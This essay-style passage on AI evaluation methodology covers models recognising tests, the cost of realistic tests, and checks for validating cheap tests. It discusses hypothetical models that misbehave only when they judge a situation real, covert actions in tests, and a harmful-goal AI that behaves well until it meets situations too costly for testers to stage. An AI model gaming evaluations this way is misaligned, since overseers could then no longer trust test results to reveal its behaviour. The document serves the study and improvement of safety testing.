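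Suppose a model scores 0.89 at telling tests from real use, and misbehaves only when it is confident that a situation is real. Suppose also that its threshold for confidence is high enough that it mistakes only 1% of tests for real use. If its ratings of how real a situation seems follow bell curves of equal width for tests and real use, it will correctly recognise about 28% of real situations. It would therefore misbehave in 1% of tests and about 28% of real cases. Ten thousand trials would measure the 1% precisely, but a tester who used it to estimate the rate in real use would underestimate that rate by a factor of about 28.

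Few models are likely to be so calculating, and evidence on how much recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. The second is one possible explanation for some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulated test.

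A tester who can't tell which of these is happening may have no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The paper also describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it is easier to trust when the researchers planted the behaviour themselves and know what to look for.

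### What realism costs

The more direct remedy is to make the test more realistic, which can cost far more than extra trials. At the prices Axios reports for unpublished software vulnerabilities, buying 20 for a hacking test would cost $1m to $2m. In the earlier release example, perfect information was worth only $4.5m, so the developer could not justify buying more than 45 to 90 vulnerabilities. The tester would also be bidding against governments that want the same vulnerabilities for attacks. One AI company suggested letting its model look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper for the tester but would expose real systems to the test.

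A test is easier to make realistic when the tester can reuse real material. A developer can continue past conversations with a new model, as in the simulated-deployment method described earlier, or set tasks from its own everyday work. It already has the code, documents and messages that an outside tester would have to invent. But small traces of the material's source can remain. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, ratings of how test-like the conversations seemed still depended on which company's model had taken part in the original.

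### Situations too expensive to stage

Vojta and a co-author argue in an essay that a capable AI system with harmful goals and the ability to plan ahead wouldn't need proof that a situation was real. It could behave well by default and act on its goals only in situations that no tester could plausibly have afforded to create. The situations with the highest stakes tend to involve large amounts of detailed, consistent, real information, so they are the most expensive to imitate. If they are right, the developer would learn nothing about how this system would behave in those situations from seeing it pass every affordable test.

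Developers could limit what the system sees in both tests and real use so that the two look alike. Vojta thinks this is worth trying but expects it to make the system less useful for the tasks where people most want it. Developers could also ask the system not to investigate whether it is being tested, and treat violations as a warning. That depends on the system following instructions, which is part of what the test is supposed to check.

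Vojta considers tests based on real work more promising. If a developer ran nine tests for every real opportunity to cause harm, and the system couldn't distinguish them and misbehaved at random, it would first misbehave during a test about nine times in ten. In practice, tests are never perfectly disguised, and a developer that tests only a small share of cases is much less likely to catch the first misbehavior in a test. A commenter on the essay replies that a system can't be sure when it is being tested, and that testers might generate surroundings cheaply as needed and rewind whenever the system notices a mistake. Vojta expects this to become expensive too, because a complex scenario has to stay consistent with everything the system has already seen.

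The argument depends on an unproven conjecture about cost and on a system that current models may not resemble. Affordable tests still find serious problems, as AISI's simulation did with GPT-6 Astra. But the argument does undermine a safety case that rests only on tests finding no problems. For the highest-stakes uses, a developer also needs protection that works after release, such as monitoring, and limits on what the model can do without approval.

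### When a cheap test is enough

A cheap test is a reasonable substitute if its results have agreed with the expensive test's on several models trained in different ways, because Prentice's condition is about differences between models. The expensive test must also have been sensitive enough to reveal a disagreement. The laboratory trial, for example, was too small to validate a written test that predicted no benefit from AI.

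The tester should also try the cheap test on cases where the correct score is known. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, and a prepared correct solution should score close to 100%. The first check would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks, and the second can reveal impossible tasks and broken graders. SWE-bench Verified shows why the model also should not have seen the test items in training. Keeping the items private makes exposure less likely, and asking the model to complete an item from memory is an inexpensive way to check for it.

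Even after these checks, the result should differ from the decision threshold by more than any error likely to remain. FrontierMath's errors apparently had little effect on how it ranked models, but they could have changed a decision based on a fixed score. A developer whose model scores 24% on a new hacking test with a 25% threshold should inspect the items and try better elicitation before running more trials. If the model scores 2%, a moderate number of faulty items probably wouldn't change the decision, as long as the token budget was large enough.

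Tests of behaviour need evidence that it makes little difference whether the model recognises it is being tested. A tester can compare a cheap simulation with a smaller set of tasks taken from real work. If the model behaves better in the simulation, the tester has reason to suspect that it recognised the test. This comparison isn't possible for situations that nobody can afford to stage, and there a cheap test should not replace other safeguards.

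Some cheap tests can be trusted only when the model scores low. If a properly elicited model can't answer written questions about steps that every attack requires, and has no reason to hide its ability, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through the attack. A low score can then make a laboratory trial unnecessary. A high score can't establish how much the model would help, as the trial by Hong and colleagues showed, so the developer has to choose between paying for a large enough trial and adding the safeguards without one.
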